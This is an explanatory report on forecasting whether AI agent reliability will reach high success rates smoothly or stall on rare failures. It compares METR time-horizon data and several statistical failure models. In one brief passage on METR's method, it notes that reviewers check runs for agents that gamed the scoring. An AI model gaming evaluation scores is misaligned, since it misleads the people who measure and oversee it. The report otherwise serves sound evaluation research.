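# Indicators that would show whether AI agent reliability gaps are closing smoothly or persisting in a long tail

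## The two forecasts and what makes an indicator informative

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's accounting software. Usage varies, and Willison (2025) notes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reserves the word for something closer to an employee or an intern. Agents complete longer tasks every few months, but they still fail often enough that people check their work, and forecasters disagree about how long the checking will last. Some think dependable performance will follow average performance after a delay that can already be roughly estimated. Others think rare failures will persist for years after the common ones have gone.

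A 90% success rate is already very good for a firm that checks the agent's work. Suppose a bookkeeping firm has an agent reconcile invoices each month for fifty small companies, matching each supplier's invoice to an order and a bank payment and flagging whatever does not match. An accountant would need six hours per company, or 300 hours a month. The agent gets the whole job right for 90% of the companies. If the accountant can review each result in half an hour, catches the five bad ones and redoes them by hand, the work takes 55 hours a month.

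Without the accountant, five companies have wrong books and nobody knows which five. The firm would have to review all fifty to find them, which is the arrangement it was trying to leave. The errors also accumulate over time. If failures strike at random, only about 53% of the companies get through six months without a bad month.

Accounting research has found something like both halves of this. Murray (2025) describes a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie in which accountants who used generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster. AccountingBench tested 2025 models on a year of real records from a software company, with each model carrying its own results forward from month to month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' after the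 first month, but were later off by more than 15%, about half a million dollars. Newer models have not obviously removed the problem. Bacudo's *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high* (2026) reports that the best of 19 models scored 77.3% on 101 accounting tasks in March 2026. DualEntry, the vendor that ran the test, has an interest in the result; its co-founder said in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* that finance "runs on validated records", not drafts.

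Reliability therefore depends on more than a high average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) splits it into consistency (whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it still works when the wording, tools or conditions change), predictability (how well its failures can be anticipated) and safety (how much damage its failures do). Even if the average stays at 90%, an agent that fails on the same five companies every month is much easier to work with than one whose failures move around, and if the agent could flag its own doubtful cases, the accountant would only need to check those.

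The usual measure of average progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the method and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. The success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of completing a particular task of that length may be much higher or lower. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about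 a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest.

A time horizon is almost meaningless without a success rate, because the horizon shrinks fast as the required rate rises. In an early case that Epoch AI worked through, a system with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of under a minute at 99%, if one naively extends the fitted curve that far.

### Two forecasts that can turn out false

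Smooth closure is the forecast that success at high reliability levels improves about as fast as average success and so arrives after a predictable delay. METR leans toward this forecast because the trends at 50% and 80% reliability look very similar, and it expects similar trends at higher levels.

The delay can be estimated from the odds of success. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, and in Epoch AI's example it also cut the horizon about fourfold. If the same rule holds, requiring 98% success (odds of 49 to 1) cuts the horizon about fiftyfold. If both horizons double every seven months, the 98% horizon needs log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings to reach today's 50% horizon, which takes a little over three years. Faster doubling would shorten the delay proportionally.

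The persistent-tail forecast is that rare failures decline much more slowly than average failures, so unsupervised use stays limited. On this view, the distance between the two horizons keeps growing, so the wait has no fixed length.

No evidence could rule out either forecast when they are stated this loosely. "Reliability will come" and "some failures will remain" are probably both true. To be testable, the forecasts need a reliability level and a date. For the level, a main contributor to the time-horizon work, writing for METR (2026), noted that some tasks where errors are costly and hard to spot need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. For the date, the end of 2030 allows for the three-year delay with some time to spare. Both forecasts can then refer to a broad sample of ordinary office and software tasks on which the best agents of late 2026 succeed half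 the time.

- Smooth closure: by the end of 2030 the best agents complete at least 98% of these tasks with no human help.
- Persistent tail: by the end of 2030 they still fail on more than 5% of them, although the 50% time horizon has kept doubling at its old pace.

A result of 96% would not settle which forecast is right, and if average progress stalled, neither forecast would be tested. The cut-offs are conventions, so someone who cares about 99.9% reliability can restate both forecasts at that level, provided they do so before seeing the results.

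### The best short case for each

The main argument for smooth closure is that failure rates have fallen broadly from one model generation to the next. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of answers that 41 language models gave to job tasks. Newer frontier models beat older ones by about the same margin on short tasks and long ones. The share of failures halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that trend continues, success rates would reach 88% to 97% by 2030, with near-perfect work perhaps by 2035.

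This support is weaker than it looks, partly because the models wrote single text answers of at most 700 words, so the study did not test agents. Mertens and colleagues also warn that near the top of the curve, a different choice of curve could move the dates a lot, though one alternative they tried gave similar results. Their data show that smooth progress can still take a long time. Frontier models reached 60% success on tasks of about an hour and a half by mid-2024, but through the third quarter of 2025 they reached 80% only on tasks of up to about five minutes. The task length at 80% could grow at the same rate as the length at 60% and still lag it by a decade. If agents improved this way, the forecast would be right about smooth progress but wrong about the 2030 date.

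Another objection is that nobody has data at the success rates that matter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that without data at 95% or 99% success "we don't know that the curves will keep going".

The main argument for a persistent tail is that rare situations are too many and too varied to train away. Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, gave the best-known version in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. After a flawless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, he thought the product was close, but the industry then spent a decade on what he calls a "march of nines". He says each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, where 90% is the first nine and 99% is the second. Tesla got through two or three nines while he was there.

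Taken literally, though, the march of nines supports smooth closure. If every nine takes the same amount of work and the pace of work holds steady, failures fall tenfold at regular intervals. For a tail to persist, each nine has to take more work than the one before. Karpathy's other remark, about "different pockets of behavior that need patching", suggests how that could happen. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time, with nine of those ten percentage points coming from ten common situations and the last point spread evenly over a thousand rare ones. Ten repairs bring the failure rate down to 1%, but the next tenfold cut takes nine hundred more.

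Whether agents are in that position depends on whether one improvement in a model fixes failures in many rare situations at once. Patel argued that it does. In his view, much of the decade in self-driving went on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have, so moving an agent into a new line of work should be like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the models really have without further work, and said they still have a lot of gaps. This seems to be the central disagreement, and further comparison with self-driving won't resolve it.

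In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real work inside AI companies is much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and is growing more slowly. If he is right, this mainly shows that the benchmarks overstate progress on real work. It favours a persistent tail only if the 50% horizon on the same work is growing faster than the 80% horizon.

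### What makes an indicator informative

Nobody can yet measure the 98% or 99% horizon well, though tracking it would be the obvious approach. METR's author estimates that a 99% figure would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, and even then an agent that fails 1% of the time would fail only about three per band. Errors in the tasks themselves would also have to stay far below 1%, or a benchmark could top out at 98% and put every model's 99% horizon at zero. Measurement is not getting easier either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "are getting harder to measure".

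A leading indicator is an observable quantity that changes before the outcome is settled and whose expected value differs between the two forecasts. In practice, it should also be hard for other factors to change.

Because the two forecasts must predict different values for an indicator, the 50% time horizon, the field's most famous number, doesn't qualify. It should keep rising under both smooth closure and a persistent tail, so another doubling is almost no evidence for either. The horizon gap, meaning an agent's 50% horizon divided by its 80% (or higher) horizon, is more informative because it should stay roughly constant under smooth closure and widen under a persistent tail. But 80% may be too low a threshold to reveal the tail. If an agent can never do 3% of tasks, however capable it becomes, those failures barely affect its 80% horizon but make a 98% success rate impossible.

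Other indicators take too long to be useful. Whether the bookkeeping firm has dropped its reviews by 2030 would show which forecast was right, but by then it is too late to help with forecasting. METR can run an evaluation in as little as one to two weeks, while a lawsuit over botched accounts may take years to reach a judgment.

The hardest requirement to meet is that nothing except the agent's reliability should change the indicator. METR points out that developers can train a model on any task that a computer can grade, so scores on gradable tasks may rise faster than performance on the job. In field data, the failure rate can change through a selection effect, which is a change in a measured rate that comes from a change in which tasks people assign. If the firm starts sending its agent only the tidy companies, for example, the failure rate drops even though the agent is no better. Human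 help can also go unreported. Karpathy told Patel that driverless cars rely on remote staff more than passengers might expect, and a company could likewise report that its agents work unattended while someone later fixes the output.

### How far one observation should move a forecast

Few indicators will meet all three requirements, so it helps to give partial credit using the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of an observation under one forecast divided by its probability under the other.

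Suppose someone starts undecided, with 50% on smooth closure and 50% on a persistent tail. (This treats them as the only two possibilities, which they aren't quite.) Over the next year the horizon gap holds steady. They judge that this had a probability of 0.6 under smooth closure and 0.3 under a persistent tail, where noise or a lucky choice of tasks could still have produced it. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so even odds become two to one:

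P(closure | steady gap) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 67%

If the gap had not held steady, the probabilities would have been 0.4 under the closure forecast and 0.7 under the long-tail forecast, and the probability of closure would have dropped from 50% to about 36%. An observation that is equally likely under both forecasts has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 50%, however impressive it looks.

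Contamination would weaken this evidence. Suppose the developers had trained heavily on similar tasks, raising the probability of a steady gap under a persistent tail from 0.3 to 0.5. The ratio would fall to 1.2, and the probability of closure would rise only to about 55%. These probabilities are judgements, and careful people will choose different ones. But writing them down before the result comes in makes it harder to read every result as support for what one already thought.

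The available evidence comes from several kinds of sources. Benchmarks give time horizons at more than one success rate, and researchers rerun identical tasks to see whether agents get consistent results. Companies log how often a person had to step in on real work. Incident records list serious failures, but these are hard to interpret without knowing how much agents were used. Surveys and usage data give some idea of how much agent work takes effect without review. Insurers, contract lawyers, legislators and courts also provide evidence through their decisions about who pays for an agent's mistakes.

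## What models of failure predict at high reliability levels

Any estimate of a 99% time horizon extrapolates a curve fitted to middling success rates. Several curves fit those rates about equally well but differ widely at 99%. Three simple models cover most of what forecasters assume. In the first, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work. In the second, the odds of failure rise by a fixed factor each time task length doubles. The third adds a failure floor to either of these, meaning a share of tasks that keep failing however long the agent's time horizon becomes. Unsourced ratios, delays and probabilities below are calculated from the models' formulas, not measured.

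### A constant chance of failure

The simplest model assumes that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute, given that it hasn't failed yet, stays the same throughout a task. This chance is called the hazard in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. As in the time horizon, the minutes measure how long the work would take a human. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model and gave it up a year later in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), but it is still the easiest one to reason with.

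Suppose the agent gets through each minute's worth of work with probability q. It gets through t minutes with probability q^t, because one failure anywhere spoils the task. If h is the task length at which this probability falls to one half, then

success(t) = 2^(−t/h)

So h is both the 50% time horizon and a half-life. An agent with a two-hour half-life finishes half of all two-hour tasks and a quarter of all four-hour tasks.

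To find the horizon at some other success rate p, set the formula equal to p and solve for t:

t_p = h × log₂(1/p)

Because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322, the 80% horizon is about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is 69 times shorter and the 99.9% horizon 693 times shorter. The agent with the two-hour half-life would reach 80% on tasks of 39 minutes, 99% on tasks of 104 seconds, and 99.9% on tasks of ten seconds.

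Under this model, the bookkeeping agent that gets 90% of its six-hour jobs right would have a half-life of about 39 hours. To get 99% right, it would need a half-life of about 414 hours, which is 10.5 times longer.

### METR's logistic curve

METR uses a different curve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adapted it from psychological testing, where it relates a person's ability to the difficulty of a question. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. In the logistic model, the log-odds fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length:

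log-odds of success = b × log₂(h/t)

Here h is again the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which says how quickly success drops as tasks get longer. Solving for the horizon at success rate p gives

t_p = h × 2^(−L/b), where L = ln(p/(1−p))

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's original task suite, which means each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR usually writes the formula with natural logarithms throughout, which makes the same slope about 0.87.

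Success at 80% means odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39/0.6 is 2.3, so the task has to halve in length 2.3 times, which makes it about 5 times shorter. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The same calculation gives 7.7 halvings for 99%, or about 200 times shorter, and 11.5 halvings for 99.9%, or about 2,900 times shorter. Under this model, the agent with a two-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of 36 seconds, and 99.9% only on tasks of two and a half seconds, which are too short to be worth delegating.

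The logistic model predicts higher failure rates on short tasks than the constant-hazard model does. With a constant hazard, halving the length of a short task halves the failure rate. In the logistic model with a slope of 0.6, it divides the failure rate by only 1.8. The difference is small after one halving but grows to a factor of about four after eleven.

Unlike the constant-hazard model, the logistic curve doesn't specify how an agent fails. It looks the same whether the agent fails occasionally on every task or always fails the same few tasks.

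### From ratios to delays

The 99% horizon has to grow by the whole ratio before it reaches the length that the 50% horizon has today. If both horizons double every D months, and R is the ratio between them, the wait is

delay = D × log₂(R)

The table uses doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months. The first is close to the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues measured over 2019 to 2025. The second is an assumption, somewhat shorter than the four months that METR thought possible from 2024 on.

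| Success rate | Constant hazard, D = 3.6 | Constant hazard, D = 7 | Logistic, D = 3.6 | Logistic, D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 11 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 98% | 18 months | 36 months | 23 months | 45 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 43 months | 28 months | 54 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 66 months | 41 months | 81 months |

Both models predict smooth closure. At the faster pace, the logistic model predicts that agents will reach 99% reliability about 28 months after they reach 50%, and 99.9% about 41 months after they reach 50%. Each further nine takes 3.3 doublings under constant hazard and 3.8 under the logistic model, so both models reproduce Karpathy's march of nines.

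The test for the end of 2030 is 98% success on tasks that the best agents of late 2026 complete half the time. If horizons double every seven months, the logistic model predicts that agents will pass it after 45 months, in mid-2030, about half a year early. The rule of thumb that horizons shrink in proportion to the odds amounts to a steeper slope of 0.69, and gives 39 months instead. At the faster pace, the logistic model predicts that agents will pass in 2028.

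These dates all depend on the slope staying fixed. If newer agents only shift the whole curve toward longer tasks, every horizon grows by the same factor and the delay stays the same, whichever curve is right. If the curve also changes shape, the delay varies.

There is some evidence that the shape is stable. METR found similar slopes for weak and strong models on its own suite, on the competitive programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and on mock mathematics contests. In a March analysis, METR (2026) hid one family of related tasks at a time, predicted each model's success on the hidden tasks, and compared several curves. A logistic curve with one slope shared by every model predicted best. But that result mostly shows that estimates of a separate slope for each model are too noisy to be worthwhile, and the same noise could easily obscure a slow change in the slope.

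The slope of success against task length did flatten on two other benchmarks, one of science questions and one of video understanding, as models approached the top scores. The best models did almost as well on the long tasks in these benchmarks as on the short ones. A slope near zero makes a time horizon nearly meaningless, and METR left the affected results out of its trends.

### What a flattening slope does

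A flatter slope shortens the horizons at the highest success rates most. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, growing tenfold in a year, while the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The 80% horizon still grows 4.5-fold, but the 99% horizon shrinks by about 30%. Someone who followed the 50% and 80% trends separately could miss this, but they would see a warning in the horizon gap, as the 80% horizon falls from one-fifth of the 50% horizon to one-eleventh.

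A widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is a warning sign, but it can have innocent explanations. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few of them can distort the whole fit. METR tested this by changing the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, so the ratio between the two horizons fell by more than half. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore flatten the fitted curve across the whole range, even when the agent's performance on hour-long tasks has not changed.

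Errors in estimated task length also flatten the slope. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks are therefore recorded as shorter or longer than they really are, which weakens the measured relation between length and success. A tentative correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, narrowing the gap between them by about 40%. METR warns against relying on these exact numbers, but the bias does seem to make measured gaps too wide, in which case delays calculated from the measured slope are too long.

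The slope can also flatten because an agent has improved. If it gets much better at day-long tasks but not at ten-minute tasks, its 50% horizon jumps and its gap widens, even though it is no less reliable on any task. Anyone interpreting the gap should therefore also check the failure rate on short tasks.

### A floor that the 80% horizon hardly registers

Now suppose the agent fails 3% of tasks whatever their length, and faces a constant hazard on the other 97%:

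success(t) = 0.97 × 2^(−t/h)

Success can't exceed 97% on even the shortest tasks, so there is no 99% horizon. With a floor, h is the half-life on the fixable tasks. Solving 2^(−t/h) = 0.5/0.97 gives a 50% horizon of t = 0.956h, and solving 2^(−t/h) = 0.8/0.97 gives an 80% horizon of t = 0.278h. The 50% horizon is therefore 3.4 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with 3.1 times in the model without a floor.

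The table shows how many times shorter than the 50% horizon each horizon is, with and without the floor.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Constant hazard, 3% floor | Logistic | Logistic, 3% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 8.8 | 13 | 18 |
| 95% | 14 | 32 | 30 | 81 |
| 99% | 69 | never reached | 202 | never reached |

The ratio of the 50% time horizon to the 80% time horizon is 3.1 for an agent that will eventually be dependable and 3.4 for one that never will be. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, which is too wide to detect that difference. Even a 5% floor on the failure rate raises the ratio only to 3.7, or from 5.0 to 6.1 in the logistic model.

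Waiting for more data doesn't help much, because the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays at a ratio of 3.4 as agents improve. When h doubles, both horizons double, so their lines on the chart run parallel indefinitely while the success rate never passes 97%. For judging whether reliability gaps are closing smoothly, a steady gap is therefore evidence against a flattening slope but almost no evidence against a floor on the failure rate, because it is about as likely with a floor as without one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). METR's finding that the 50% and 80% trends have nearly the same doubling time has the same limitation.

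A failure-rate floor can matter even if it is temporary. A 3% floor that halves every two and a half years, about as fast as failures fell in Mertens and colleagues' ratings of text answers, would take four years to reach 1% and over twelve to reach 0.1%.

One of the alternative curves in METR's March analysis sets a floor on failure. It multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so an agent always has at least a 0.5% chance of failing. METR based the figure loosely on research in which people fail at trivial tasks between 0.5% and 1% of the time. This curve predicted results on hidden tasks about as well as the ordinary logistic curve. It puts the 99% horizon at about 450 times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with about 200 times shorter under the logistic curve, and it has no 99.9% horizon because predicted success never exceeds 99.5%. METR's data are therefore about equally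 compatible with agents reaching 99.9% reliability as the logistic curve implies and with their never reaching it.

### Hazards that change during a task

A constant hazard is only the simplest case. An agent could be most likely to fail early, when it may misread the instructions, and safer once it is under way. It could also get worse as it goes, building on its own mistakes. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows for both:

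success(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for the humans who attempted the same tasks. This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of constant hazard.

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard predicts higher reliability than a constant hazard on tasks longer than that horizon and lower reliability on shorter ones, because more of the failures come early. The ratio between two horizons is the constant-hazard ratio raised to the power 1/k. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1,160 times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with 69 times under a constant hazard.

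The Weibull and logistic curves give very different predictions at high reliability levels, and the data can't show which is right. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and the logistic curve for another seven. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at about a twentieth of the logistic figure, and concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

A factor of twenty delays the forecast date by only 4.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the faster pace and two and a half years at the slower one. Whether k changes as agents improve matters more. Hamilton found no link between k and model size, and considered this worrying because bigger models weren't learning to recover the way people do. Ord also observes that k has barely changed over the years, while the overall hazard has fallen at every stage of a task. But if k is fixed, the ratios between horizons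 at different reliability levels stay constant, so the horizons grow at the same rate. Hamilton's fits, if they are right, therefore support smooth closure with a longer delay.

The human figure is somewhat suspect because Kwa and colleagues paid their human testers in a way that rewarded guessing quickly or giving up early on tasks they might not finish. Quitting early produces a hazard that starts high and then falls, so the pay scheme may explain part of the contrast between humans and agents.

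A more basic objection, which applies to the agents too, is that the data compare different tasks of different lengths rather than following one task as it grows. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant hazard in each task. As task length increases from zero to one hour, average success falls by 28%. Between four and eight hours, it falls by only about 8% per hour, because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks and most of its remaining successes are on easy ones. The average hazard falls steeply even though each task's hazard is constant.

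Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is at METR's average slope, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce the logistic curve exactly. Hazards that rise during each task can also produce it. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help separate these cases. Under assumptions that can't be checked with the data, Zhao finds that the hazard did not fall for five frontier models in METR's first release. In the later release, whether the hazard fell depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also acknowledges that an apparently rising hazard may only mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

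Some researchers expect hazards to rise. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that reliability falls faster than independent errors would imply, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. They ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 for tasks of two hours or more. That drop doesn't look faster than a constant hazard would produce. With a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at five minutes would succeed only 8% of the time at two hours (0.9 to the 24th power). The comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit. On document tasks, the score hardly changed with length, falling from 0.74 to 0.71, which suggests that most of those failures had little to do with task length.

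Agents have also become better at changing approach when an action fails. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too soon.

Whether reliability gaps close smoothly or persist in a long tail probably depends more on the mix of easy and hard tasks than on what happens within any one task. A failure floor is the extreme case, in which one group of tasks has a half-life of nearly zero and never improves. The tail closes on schedule if each new model lengthens the half-life of hard and easy tasks alike, but it persists if the hardest few percent lag behind, even as the average hazard keeps falling.

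### How many clean runs it takes

Someone could skip the curves and test high reliability directly. This takes more runs than most people expect. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is f and its runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − f)^n. To rule out a failure rate of f with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance:

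(1 − f)^n = 0.05

If each run fails independently with probability f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so f ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 300 runs, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

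The agent also has to be more reliable than the standard it is trying to meet. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have an even chance, it needs a failure rate of about one in 4,300. If it fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because running one invoice job 3,000 times shows how the agent handles that job but very little about how it would handle the next client's books. A claim about a whole line of work needs varied tasks, which are scarce. METR (2026) has 228 tasks in its current suite, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It has measured human times for only five of those 31. If an agent completed all 31, its failure rate on such tasks could still be about 9%.

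Copies of the same model do not fail independently either. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often they do. Suppose the bookkeeping firm adds a second agent to check the first, and each misses 10% of problems. If their mistakes were independent, 1% of problems would get past both, but if they share a model and tend to miss the same problems, the figure could be close to 10%.

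Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the Weibull prediction from the logistic one at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

Detecting a failure floor of a few percent takes much less testing, as long as the tasks are easy enough. On tasks a thousand times shorter than an agent's 50% horizon, the logistic model predicts a failure rate of about 0.25%, and a 3% floor raises it to about 3.2%. In 300 such tasks, we would expect about one failure without the floor and ten with it. Three failures or fewer would be about 80 times more likely without the floor, so that result would be far stronger evidence against a floor than another year of parallel trends in the 50% and 80% horizons.

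METR's original suite included 66 tasks that take a person under a minute, and several models had success rates on them that round to 100%. That is too few tasks to settle the matter, since an agent with a 3% floor on its failure rate would pass all 66 about 13% of the time. Hamilton also objects that short tasks differ in kind from long ones. An agent might have no floor on one-minute jobs but still have one on six-hour jobs, where there is more room for complications such as irregularities in a client's books. A clean result on short tasks would therefore rule out only a floor that applies to tasks of all lengths. Someone would also have to check each failure by hand for errors in the task itself, though this is manageable with ten failures.

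Reliability evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues note that when the model, the prompt or a tool changes, earlier test results may no longer apply, and the affected parts need testing again. A firm that spent months collecting 3,000 clean runs might have to start again when its supplier releases a new model.

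## Benchmark evidence on the gap between 50% and 80% time horizons

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success, and the ratio of the first to the second is the best public record of the horizon gap. The ratio was about five for most of 2025, then rose above ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that rise probably comes from how METR fits its curves. METR's suite has few tasks left that the newest agents fail, so it is hard to tell whether the gap has narrowed since.

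### Two horizons from one curve

METR first times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. If there are no successful attempts, a researcher estimates the length. The professionals are as new to each task as a new contractor would be, so METR thinks its lengths probably overstate how long someone who already knew the project would take.

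The agent then attempts each task six times independently, for roughly a thousand runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring, and the human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Finally, METR fits its logistic curve, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. A task from a family of nine has a third of the weight of a task that is the only one in its family.

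METR calculates both horizons from this one curve, rather than separately estimating the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. A logistic curve has only a position and a slope, and the slope alone determines the gap between the horizons. Results on both two-minute and ten-hour tasks therefore affect the gap.

METR could calculate a 99% horizon from the same curve, but it doesn't publish one. Measuring it well would require many more tasks with almost no errors in them, including very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on reliably. METR's expectation that higher success rates will follow a similar trend therefore rests only on the results at 50% and 80%.

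### The published pairs

Comparing horizons from different versions of the task suite can make the gap look larger than it is. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised some of the old ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. Dividing the new 50% figure by the old 80% figure of 25 minutes would give a ratio of 8.6, compared with 5.5 using the old figures for both.

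The table therefore uses only the old suite. The 50% horizons and their confidence intervals are from METR. The 80% horizons are also METR's results, but they are taken from secondary sources. The first three are from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the last is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Agent | 50% horizon (interval) | 80% horizon | Horizon gap |
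|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 20 min | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min (44–144) | 20 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 27 min | 10.7 |

The first three gaps are within the fourfold to sixfold range that Kwa and colleagues found for models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.5's gap is larger because its 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

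Extending the two fitted curves to 99% success gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 29 seconds and Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 7 seconds. Taken literally, this would mean that the newer model is less reliable on short tasks despite being far better at long ones, which would be strong evidence against the reliability gap closing smoothly.

Opus 4.6 seemed to have a similar gap on the enlarged suite. METR's March 2026 analysis puts its 50% horizon at just under 12 hours and implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so the ratio between them was probably 10 or 11.

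### Why the gap doubled

Part of the increase came from a mistake in how METR fitted its curves. Until 3 March 2026, METR penalised steep slopes, a common statistical technique (regularisation) that had no good justification here. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. It lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest agents and generally shortened the 80% horizons of all agents, so it widened the gap most for the strongest ones. Every pair of horizons in the table predates the fix.

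Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's 50% horizon fell by the full 20%, the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon would drop from 10.7 to 8.6, and a longer 80% horizon would lower it further. But the Opus 4.6 figures already exclude the penalty, and that model's ratio is still above ten, so something else must be widening the gap.

The more likely cause is the few very easy tasks that agents sometimes fail. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowers Opus 4.6's gap to less than 4.5. METR also fitted about ten other kinds of curve to the original results. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If a single curve made both changes in full for Opus 4.6, its gap would be under four. METR's tentative correction for errors in task length would instead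 bring the gap to about 6.5. Similar adjustments would also lower older models' gaps, though probably by less, since their results generally depend less on the choice of curve.

So the true gap for Opus 4.6 may well be close to the gaps of early 2025. This is only partly reassuring, because the failures on easy tasks were real, and an agent that can do a day's work half the time but occasionally fails a two-minute task fits the persistent-tail forecast. Those failures make the slope of the logistic curve misleading, but counting them directly would still be useful.

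Even without these problems, the gap is too noisy to show a change between two models. If we hold each 80% horizon fixed and use only the interval around the 50% horizon, GPT-5's gap could be from 2.7 to 11, and Opus 4.5's from 4 to 47. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which allows a gap from under 5 to about 60. It also quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

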